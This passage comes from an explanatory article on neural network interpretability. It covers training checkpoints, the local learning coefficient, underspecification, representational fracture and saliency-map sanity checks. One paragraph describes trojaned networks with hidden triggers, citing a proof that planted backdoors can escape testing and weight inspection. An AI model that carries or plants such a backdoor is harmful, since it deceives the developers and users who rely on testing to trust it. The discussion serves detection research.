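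The paper also answers several objections. Some engineers say that systems keep improving without a theory, and the paper replies that success at one scale gives limited guidance for the next. Others think networks are too complicated or too random for a theory, and the paper cites thermodynamics and genetics as fields that use statistics to study random processes. Biderman and colleagues accept that people who work on safety often need quick repairs after training, and want to add to those repairs, not replace them.

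### Public checkpoints

Following a network through training requires somebody to save its intermediate weights as checkpoints. In 2023, most public language models came with few checkpoints or only the final one. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each family, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. They trained 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and published 154 checkpoints of each.

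Training took 143,000 steps, each of which used about two million tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers saved checkpoints, or copies of the weights, at the start and after every 1,000 steps. They saved ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, because networks change fastest at the beginning. There are two models of each size, one trained on a public collection of text and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. All the models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes without differences in the data affecting the results. They can also look up exactly which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

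This lets researchers rerun part of a model's training with one change. The Pythia researchers repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training after changing most of the masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the targeted test. Because the original and retrained models share everything up to the point where the data changed, the comparison supports the claim that changing the pronouns reduced the bias.

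*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to show the effect of the random start, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The other main source is the OLMo family. *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, with tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released thousands of checkpoints for models with up to 32 billion weights. Modern language models go through several stages of training on different kinds of data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) provides every intermediate checkpoint and the final model from each stage.

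### One analysis at many checkpoints

The simplest method is the one Saphra proposed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, examines about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, drawn from these families and one other, to test ideas about when models acquire different skills.

Researchers can also compare a model with something simpler at each checkpoint. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared models with tables of word counts. In a two-word table, the probability of "iguana" after "that" is the number of times "that iguana" occurs in a body of text divided by the number of times "that" occurs. Longer tables use more of the preceding words. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions were closest to those based on single-word frequencies. Later they were closest to those of the two-word table, then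 the three-, four- and five-word tables in turn. Trott says other researchers have found this order in models of different sizes trained on different texts.

Researchers can also compare training runs that differ only in their random seed. According to Trott, a 2025 study of PolyPythias found that such runs go through four phases. At first the models had learned little and gave nearly uniform predictions. Their predictions then quickly became similar, moved apart and slowly became similar again, though this last phase was weak in the smallest models. Trott suggests that the models first agree because they all learn simple word frequencies, and then disagree because they generalise in different ways, but he calls this speculative.

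Trott and Pam Rivière also followed a mechanism and a behaviour together, studying how models distinguish the two meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a transformer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current one. At each checkpoint, they measured how strongly each head linked "lamb" to the word before it, and how closely the model's internal representations of ambiguous words matched human judgements of meaning. In one small Pythia model, two of the four heads in the third layer began to attend to the informative word at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings.

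They then switched off selected heads at every checkpoint. This had no effect early in training, before the ability had appeared. Later it reduced performance but never removed the ability completely, and it had less effect in larger models, where several heads did similar work. Testing every checkpoint is more informative than a single ablation at the end of training because it also shows whether the damage begins when the ability appears.

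### Splitting the average loss

Developers normally follow training by plotting the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The plotted curve averages this over thousands of tokens and usually falls smoothly.

The average error can fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly, provided that it learns them at different times. The average also doesn't show which examples have improved. In the half-trained XOR network, for example, the first training step lowered the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.14, but only the case with both inputs on improved.

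Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, first split the loss by example and then grouped examples whose losses fell at the same times. But one example may require several skills learned at different moments, so they split the loss again, by the direction in which the weights moved. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. For example x and directions b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

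ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b (b·∇L(x)) (b·Δθ)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for that example, and Δθ is the change in the weights. The first bracket is how fast the loss changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. If one direction contributes −0.20 and another +0.15, the example's loss falls by only 0.05, and neither contribution is visible in its curve. The researchers chose the directions in which the average loss has the greatest curvature and added a correction for that curvature.

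They tested the method, called POLCA, on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the positions (thousands, hundreds and so on) but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About a third of the POLCA groups had their breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups from the ordinary curves did.

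Kangaslahti and colleagues then used POLCA on an English language model with 40 million weights. The groups were less tidy, but many matched grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, which is a lenient standard because a direction can have several groups. The addition result is more convincing because the researchers knew which digits involved a carry.

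### The local learning coefficient

Researchers in developmental interpretability, named after developmental biology, look for stages in training without first choosing a skill or an example. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed understanding a trained network by studying the phase transitions, or sudden changes of structure, through which it developed. To find these transitions, the researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the current ones.

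Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum w*, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and the LLC, written λ, says how quickly:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The full definition includes a logarithmic factor, needed only in some cases. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so halving ε halves the area, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²·w₂⁴ instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero. Halving ε then reduces the area by only about 16%, and λ is ¼.

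A low LLC therefore means that the weights can vary a lot without affecting the loss, and Lau and colleagues regard such a network as simpler. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights, and each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers the LLC by ½. Real networks have many ways to change their weights without affecting the loss, such as the rescaling that changed the counting network's weights but not its outputs.

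Nobody can calculate this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by starting at w* and taking many small training steps with random noise added, while a restoring term pulls the weights back towards w*. They then calculate

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss at the sampled settings − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β is a constant that controls the sampling. If the loss hardly rises when the weights wander, the estimate is low.

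The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. It says that an ideal learner with n examples prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 569 and 607, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 2,000 they are about 1,076 and 1,028, and the preference switches. The theory describes a learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights at once, however, while gradient descent follows a single path. The founders of developmental interpretability conjecture that the two kinds of transition correspond.

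### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched the divisions.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
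|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two heads in the first layer attended increasingly to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two induction heads formed in the second layer |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

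An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that the same token will follow again. After LM4, the model was better at predicting the later parts of an unusual name such as "Dursley" once the name had appeared in the text.

The second model, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer zero, the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell sharply in these stages while many weights near the output went to zero. In a fifth stage, the researchers again found no significant change.

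Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The first four stages of the language model appeared every time, but the fifth split into two further stages in three of the runs. The second model had the same five stages in every run. This is good evidence that the stages aren't due to one particular random start, at least in these two models.

The study is weaker evidence that the LLC explains why networks develop in stages. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is normally not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates, but they regard the reason as an open problem. The boundaries between stages also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it has to be to count as level. The LLC changed at about the same times as the network's structure and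 behaviour, but the researchers did not show that one caused the other. Their theory also does not yet explain the stages in which the LLC fell.

In their 2023 post, Hoogland and colleagues had listed ways the approach could fail. Phase transitions might account for few of the important structures, or happen so constantly that studying them simplifies nothing. They might also involve most of the network at once, or produce structures that nobody can combine into an account of the finished model. POLCA's results suggest that many small breakthroughs lie beneath a smooth curve, which makes it seem less likely that transitions explain too little and more likely that they are too frequent to be useful. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post later, called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment but doubted that phase transitions should be its central object. She thought explaining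 how networks generalise to new cases was important enough to be central instead.

### Costs and objections

Analysing a network at many checkpoints can take a lot of storage and computing time. Saphra wrote that repeating an analysis at several checkpoints adds very little work, which is true of a quick analysis on a public model. But at two bytes per weight, the 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model occupy about 3.7 terabytes. Kangaslahti and colleagues took measurements every 20 steps, and saving that model as often would require about 170 terabytes. They acknowledge that such frequent checkpoints may be infeasible for large models and that fewer would make the groups harder to find. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a specialised processor to estimate the LLC throughout the training of their 3-million-weight language model, although a reduced version took about two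 hours per run on a different type of chip.

Lack of access is the main obstacle to studying how commercial models change during training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's interior rarely provide intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Outside researchers therefore have to study training in open models, many of them small, and can only guess how far the results apply to the systems most people use.

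A training history can also suggest false causes. A structure that appears just before an ability may not have produced it, because many parts of a network change at once, especially early in training. Widely spaced checkpoints make causes harder to identify because they hide the order of the changes between them. Trott warns that even the match between his curves for heads and word meanings did not prove that the heads were involved, so he and Rivière switched the heads off.

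Knowing how a structure arose is also not enough to tell what it does now. Feathers probably evolved before flight, so a biologist who knew only how they began could be wrong about what a swift uses them for. Similarly, a unit that once helped a network count word pairs may do something else by the end of training. A researcher has to intervene in the finished network to find out what the unit does there. Testing whether one structure was needed for another to develop requires changing the training itself, for instance by delaying the first structure and checking whether the second is delayed too.

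## Does the interior reveal anything that testing does not?

Heat maps, whole-network measures and training histories all take more work than counting a network's mistakes. The work is worthwhile if networks with the same test score can differ in ways that matter, and if looking inside reveals differences that testers would miss. There is good evidence that such networks can differ. It is less clear that looking inside reveals more than testing does, partly because researchers have mostly compared whole-network measures with ordinary test scores.

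### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times from different random starts.

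They then ran all the networks on *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check a particular kind of behaviour. One of these, ImageNet-C, consists of the ordinary test images after a program has degraded them, for example by blurring. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

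| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the networks did worse on the stress tests, but some did much worse than others. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on degraded ones compared with the others. The larger network was far more accurate, but its results still depended on the random start.

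Even on ordinary images, pairs of the ResNets gave different answers for an average of 16% of the pictures. They had the same score because they made different mistakes in about equal numbers. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on about half the pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Breiman had already found many equally good solutions when he retrained a small network 100 times. D'Amour and colleagues add that the differences can matter in practice. Developers can't tell the networks apart with the ordinary held-out test, so which one they get depends on chance.

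A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine this difference, but not β or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2, because 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.5 both equal 0.2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second. In a simulation of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D largely determined the forecast.

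They found similar variation in systems meant for practical use. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test, and sampling error was unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Its accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but small samples could explain most of this. Only one of the four skin types they checked showed more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), and they call the analysis exploratory.

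The clearest social example comes from BERT, a language model from 2018. Researchers trained 100 versions of it to rate how similar two sentences are, and the ratings of each version correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this difference and the share of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others, so versions with similar scores relied on gender to very different degrees.

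D'Amour and colleagues discovered all this without interpreting any hidden units. Their evidence shows that one test score is not enough, and they mainly recommend more testing.

### A flaw that the test rewarded

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, described the project with colleagues in 2015. The neural network was the most accurate. Another model produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

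The pattern was real, because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers could not see whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, but it had trained on the same kind of records, so they considered it too risky to use and preferred a less accurate model they could read.

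D'Amour and colleagues cite the pneumonia project as an example of a problem distinct from underspecification. The 50 ResNets score about the same on an ordinary test, but a pneumonia model that treats asthma as protective scores better than one that doesn't, because asthma patients also died less often in the held-out records. Retraining with a new seed or adding more records from the same hospitals would not fix this.

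Someone who had only the outputs could still have found the flaw by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk went up. That test is quick, but someone has to suspect asthma first, whereas a doctor reading a list of rules can spot the flaw without suspecting anything in advance. The case is therefore a strong argument for models that people can read, as Rudin recommends, but a weaker one for inspecting neural networks, because nobody found the flaw by looking inside one.

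### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output for every input in a complete set. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. When researchers run the network on every pixel, they see everything it does within the frame. They can also map each hidden unit's activation at every position, so they don't have to guess what the unit does from a few examples.

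The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered their networks to make the next generation. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rearranging the first into ordinary layers and replacing its weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

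The hidden units of the two networks look very different. The evolved network has separate units for the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and nothing is symmetrical until the output layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, but it still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it computes the skull's two similar sides separately, and *entangled*, because a change to one part of the picture disturbs others.

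One objection is that the order in the trained network could lie in combinations of units rather than in single ones. The researchers therefore also examined combinations and moved the weights in random directions, and the difference remained. They also published every weight variation, not just the ones they printed. But they analysed only three pictures in depth, all from a site where people had selected what to keep. The two methods also differ in several ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, people guided the search, and nobody set a fixed target. An earlier experiment suggests that the lack of a fixed target matters most, because the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when researchers told it to reproduce particular Picbreeder images.

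Someone who wants only this skull has no reason to care how the network is organised internally. Kumar and colleagues argue that the organisation matters to anyone who wants to build on the network, for example by teaching it to draw other faces. That is plausible, but changing one weight at a time is quite different from further training, which changes all the weights. A more direct test would be to train both networks on a new face and compare how quickly they learn it.

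Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. Much of their evidence comes from outputs. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but it gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. It may have used separate procedures to add different kinds of things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from its answers whether the procedures had merged or the model had learned to handle more cases.

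They also cite a study of the internals of a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of the pieces using many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of squares. Testing its ability to predict legal moves would not have revealed this.

### Would better tests be enough?

Defenders of testing can reply that better tests would expose any difference that matters. If an internal difference between two networks ever changes their outputs, some input will show it, and otherwise it cannot affect someone who uses the networks unchanged. For example, the two XOR networks agree on the four binary inputs but disagree at (0.5, 0.5). The two skull networks may well disagree at coordinates outside the frame, where nobody trained the second to match the first.

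This reply is correct, but somebody has to find the right input. Pixelated images are a standard stress test because researchers already knew that networks have trouble with them. Nobody had thought to test whether a horse detector relied on a copyright watermark until a heat map highlighted the watermark. Looking inside can help people decide what to test, even if the final evidence comes from outputs.

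Finding the right input is harder if someone has hidden it. A *trojaned* network behaves normally unless the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Ballester and colleagues list detecting these networks among the uses of topology. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. They also showed that in some simple kinds of network, examining the weights doesn't help either. Examining the interior may therefore reveal a trigger that testing would miss, but it isn't guaranteed to.

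Tests of a finished network also show little about how it will respond if developers change it, as they often do by training it further or removing some of its weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes Kumar and colleagues' result as two representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. A developer can find out how a network responds to a change by making the change and testing its outputs again, but this requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

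### Predicting accuracy from the weights

Whole-network measures could in principle help with the search for the right input, because those that use only the weights don't require choosing an input. They would be useful only if they predict something about the network's behavior.

A network's weights contain information about its accuracy. The strongest results come from *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), which used 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four sets of images. Predictors given only simple statistics of the weights ranked the networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. They also ranked networks trained on a set of images that the predictors had never encountered.

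But a predictor like this has to learn from the tested accuracy of many other networks, and it estimates a number that a test provides directly. It is useful to someone who has no test data, but it wouldn't help with the 50 ResNets, because even a perfect predictor of ordinary accuracy would give them all nearly the same score. Researchers would need to predict results on stress tests to find what the ordinary test misses.

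La Malfa and colleagues found in 2021 that node strengths spread out as accuracy rose, but they only compared distributions and didn't fit a predictor. Their accuracy bands were also ten percentage points wide, so the top band groups a network that is 91% accurate with one that is 98% accurate. We can therefore learn little from their design about networks that score alike.

A more serious problem is that many of the weaker networks came from stopping training early. If the weights start close to zero, they tend to spread out as training continues. The spread of node strengths may therefore reflect how long a network has trained, and only indirectly how good it is. An exception in the results fits this explanation. Among fully connected networks that started with larger weights, the most accurate had a comparatively narrow spread.

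La Malfa and colleagues also tracked one six-layer network as it trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, until it reached 70% accuracy. Layer fluctuation rose with accuracy in every layer except the fifth. This was a single training run, and accuracy and training time again rose together.

In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues found no correlation between node strength, which is the sum of a unit's weights, and their newer measures, which use real inputs. Node strength therefore seems to show little about how strongly real inputs activate a unit. The researchers took this as a reason to include data in such measures.

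### Topology and the training curve

In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) proposed monitoring training with topology. After every update, they described the network's weights with persistent homology and measured the distance between this description and the previous one. They added up these distances and compared the running total with accuracy on held-out validation data. Each experiment used five seeds.

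The average correlation was 0.89 on MNIST, 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of colour photographs, and 0.62 on Reuters news articles. When the researchers placed the network on top of fixed convolutional layers, which their method doesn't cover, the correlations fell to 0.42 and 0.61. The paper states that all the averages exceed 0.8, but its own table includes lower ones.

Even the high correlations are weak evidence, because a running total of distances can only rise and validation accuracy also usually rises during training. Suppose accuracy closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its final value between one measurement and the next. Over 20 measurements, as many as the researchers used, the measurement number alone would have a correlation of about 0.88 with accuracy. The topological measure would have to correlate with accuracy more strongly than that to show that it reflects more than training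 time.

When Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues trained a network with only four units per layer, it couldn't learn the task, and its topological description also failed to settle. But in some experiments the description settled before accuracy did, so settling doesn't reliably show that training has finished. They built no predictor of accuracy. They also criticise an earlier attempt to estimate test error from topology, because its estimates had large errors and fitting it required some of the test data it was meant to replace.

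*Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gabella, 2019) uses topology to describe the path weights take during training. In one small MNIST network whose weights all started at zero, the incoming weights of the 100 hidden units moved together at first, then split into only 12 branches by the end of training. A test score would not show this grouping. Gabella suggests that the number of branches indicates the layer's effective capacity. In the output layer, the weights for the digits 7 and 9 separated at about the time the network stopped mistaking most nines for sevens. But a table of the network's mistakes shows this confusion more directly, and Gabella did not use the branches to predict anything.

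Girrbach and colleagues found that neural persistence depends on the variance of the weights and on how much large weights cluster around the same units. The second factor makes the measure useful in a network with a single layer of weights, but they found no relevant clustering in the later layers of deep networks, so there it essentially measures only the variance. Averaging over the layers also ignores how one layer connects to the next, so they proposed a version that covers the whole network at once.

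Filan and colleagues came closer to measuring something that accuracy doesn't show. They found that trained networks often divide into groups of neurons better than shuffled versions of the same networks do. They also changed the training procedure to encourage such groups, which made fully connected networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy but clearly different arrangements of weights. The researchers hoped the groups would make networks easier to understand, but they did not show that the more easily divided networks were more reliable.

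### Ranking published models

In their comparison of hundreds of published models, Martin and colleagues also tested norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. Norms tracked accuracy well among properly trained models but often failed to distinguish them from poorly trained ones. The exponents of the power-law tails distinguished the two groups better.

Martin and colleagues compared OpenAI's first GPT model with a GPT-2 model of similar design that had trained on much more text. In most of their comparisons, better models had smaller norms. GPT had smaller norms than GPT-2 despite being the worse model, but its exponents were unusually large, which correctly suggested poor training. This supports their claim that such measures can reveal problems that reported accuracy does not, at least for someone who has the weights but can't run a suitable test.

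Martin and Mahoney reported a complication in 2021, when they analysed networks from a public contest to predict how well networks handle new data. Their measure α̂ combines the shape of a layer's spectrum (the exponent) with its scale (the largest eigenvalue), and they tested the two separately. Scale predicted performance well across all the networks but could predict it poorly among networks with the same number of layers, where shape predicted it well. Shape could predict poorly when they compared networks of different depths.

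This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a collection disappears or reverses within each group. Suppose two shallow networks score 1 and 2 on some measure and have accuracies of 70% and 72%, while two deep networks score 5 and 6 and have accuracies of 60% and 62%. Across all four, higher scores generally go with lower accuracy, but within each pair the network with the higher score is more accurate. A developer who used the overall trend to choose between two versions of the same design would choose the less accurate one.

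A strong correlation across hundreds of published models may therefore mostly reflect differences between designs. Developers more often have to choose between networks of the same design trained with different settings or seeds, so they need evidence from comparisons of such networks.

### Changing the score without changing the network

Some measures also change when the network's behaviour does not, as layer fluctuation did when we rescaled the counting network for XOR. Node strength is a particularly poor guide to which units a developer could remove. In the counting network, h1 scores 3 and h2 scores 0, so a program that removed the lowest-scoring unit would remove h2, which the network needs.

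The score of h1 is no more reliable. Because h1 is a ReLU unit with zero bias, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large for every input. If we then divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input, but h1 now scores 10 + 10 + 0.1 = 20.1. The same rescaling works for any ReLU unit if we also multiply its bias by 10, and it would raise h2's score from 0 to 10 + 10 − 0.2 = 19.8.

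Other measures from the same family change too.

| | Original network | After rescaling h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the four binary inputs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Node strength of h1 | 3 | 20.1 |
| Layer fluctuation | 1.5 | 10.05 |
| Weighted sum in h1 for the input (1, 1) | 2 | 20 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the hidden layer | 2 | 101 |
| Neural persistence of the output layer | 0.5 | 1.27 |

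La Malfa and colleagues' newer neuron strength is the weighted sum, so adding data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Dividing every weight by the largest in the network, as Rieck and colleagues and Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues do, doesn't solve it either. The division cancels a change that multiplies all the weights by the same number, but not a change to one unit.

Ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided units. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the sum of a ReLU unit's squared incoming weights (including its bias) minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays the same during training. If all the weights start near zero, the two sums therefore stay close together. This may be one reason simple statistics can rank similarly trained networks. Such rankings are less reliable if the networks started with weights of different sizes, or if someone has since altered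 the weights.

### Measures that rescaling does not affect

One way to avoid the problem is to multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output. The product for the path from x1 through h1 equals 1·1 = 1 before the rescaling and 10·0.1 = 1 after it. The product for the path through h2 is 1·(−2) = −2. If we ignore the signs and add each unit's two products, h1 scores 2 and h2 scores 4, so a program would no longer treat h2 as useless. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues based a training method on these products in 2015. But the products leave out the biases and don't show how often each path is active.

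Another solution is to put every unit into a standard form before measuring it, for instance by rescaling it so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1. The node strength of h1 is then about 2.83 whether or not someone has rescaled the unit beforehand. But the choice of standard form is arbitrary, and fixing the size of the outgoing weight instead would give a different score.

Researchers can also switch a unit off and measure how much the output changes. Without h1, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and −2, so the average squared change is 1.5. Without h2, they are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the average squared change is 1. Rescaling can't affect these results, because they depend only on the network's outputs, but the mix of inputs can. If both inputs were on in only 1% of cases, the average squared change without h2 would be 0.04, and h2 would look unimportant despite being essential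 in those cases.

The local learning coefficient avoids the problem for the network as a whole. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area halves when ε halves, so the coefficient is 1. If we rescale w₁ so that the loss becomes 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but that area still halves when ε halves, so the coefficient stays at 1. However, calculating the coefficient requires the loss on training examples, which people who download a published model often don't have.

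## Do the pictures show what the network has learned?

A heat map can be accurate but misleading. In the counting network for XOR, the output is h1 − 2·h2. At (0.2, 0.3), only h1 is active, so the gradient with respect to each input is +1. At (1, 1), both hidden units are active, so each gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. A heat map of the gradients at either point is correct near that point, but neither map shows the rule "exactly one input is on".

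The gradient at least describes the network correctly at one point. Since 2018, researchers have found that some other heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, and that synthesised images of single units can also mislead.

### Scrambling the network

Nobody has a set of correct heat maps to check new ones against, so researchers often judged them by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't need correct heat maps. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a heat map that explains the network should change when the weights do.

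"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. After each step, the paper compared a new heat map for the same photograph with the original. It also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others.

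When the network was scrambled, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation's map stayed the same however much was scrambled. Guided Backpropagation combines the rules of the gradient and deconvolution, so it passes a value back through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the value is positive. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined picture that Selvaraju and colleagues had shown to online workers, also failed the test. Its fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation.

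The counting network shows that a map can stay the same when the weights change. If we change the weight from h2 to the output from −2 to −0.5, the network outputs 1.5 at (1, 1), so it no longer computes XOR. The gradient there changes from −1 to +0.5 for each input. Guided Backpropagation gives +1 for each input both before and after the change, because it discards the negative value going back to h2, whatever its size.

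Two other methods gave mixed results. Both multiply each pixel's value by a gradient. One uses the gradient at the photograph itself, and the other, Integrated Gradients, uses the average gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the photograph. Once the top layers were random, the signs in these maps were almost unrelated to the original ones, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph, so someone judging by eye could easily miss the change. Because both methods multiply by the pixel values, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of a bright object survives.

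In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how digits relate to labels should therefore look quite different for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did look different. The Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as important, and a viewer might well have accepted it as an explanation.

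The researchers also compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. An edge detector would draw the outline of a bird whatever the network's answer was, so a similar outline in a heat map doesn't by itself show that the network recognised the shape. A viewer may still conclude that it did if the network's answer is "bird".

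### Why some heat maps resemble the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel worked out why Guided Backpropagation behaves like this. They started with a small convolutional network with random weights. A unit is active on a patch of the image only if its filter matches the patch well enough to give a positive sum. Each active unit's filter looks like noise on its own, but the average of many looks like the patch, because they all resemble it slightly and their differences cancel out.

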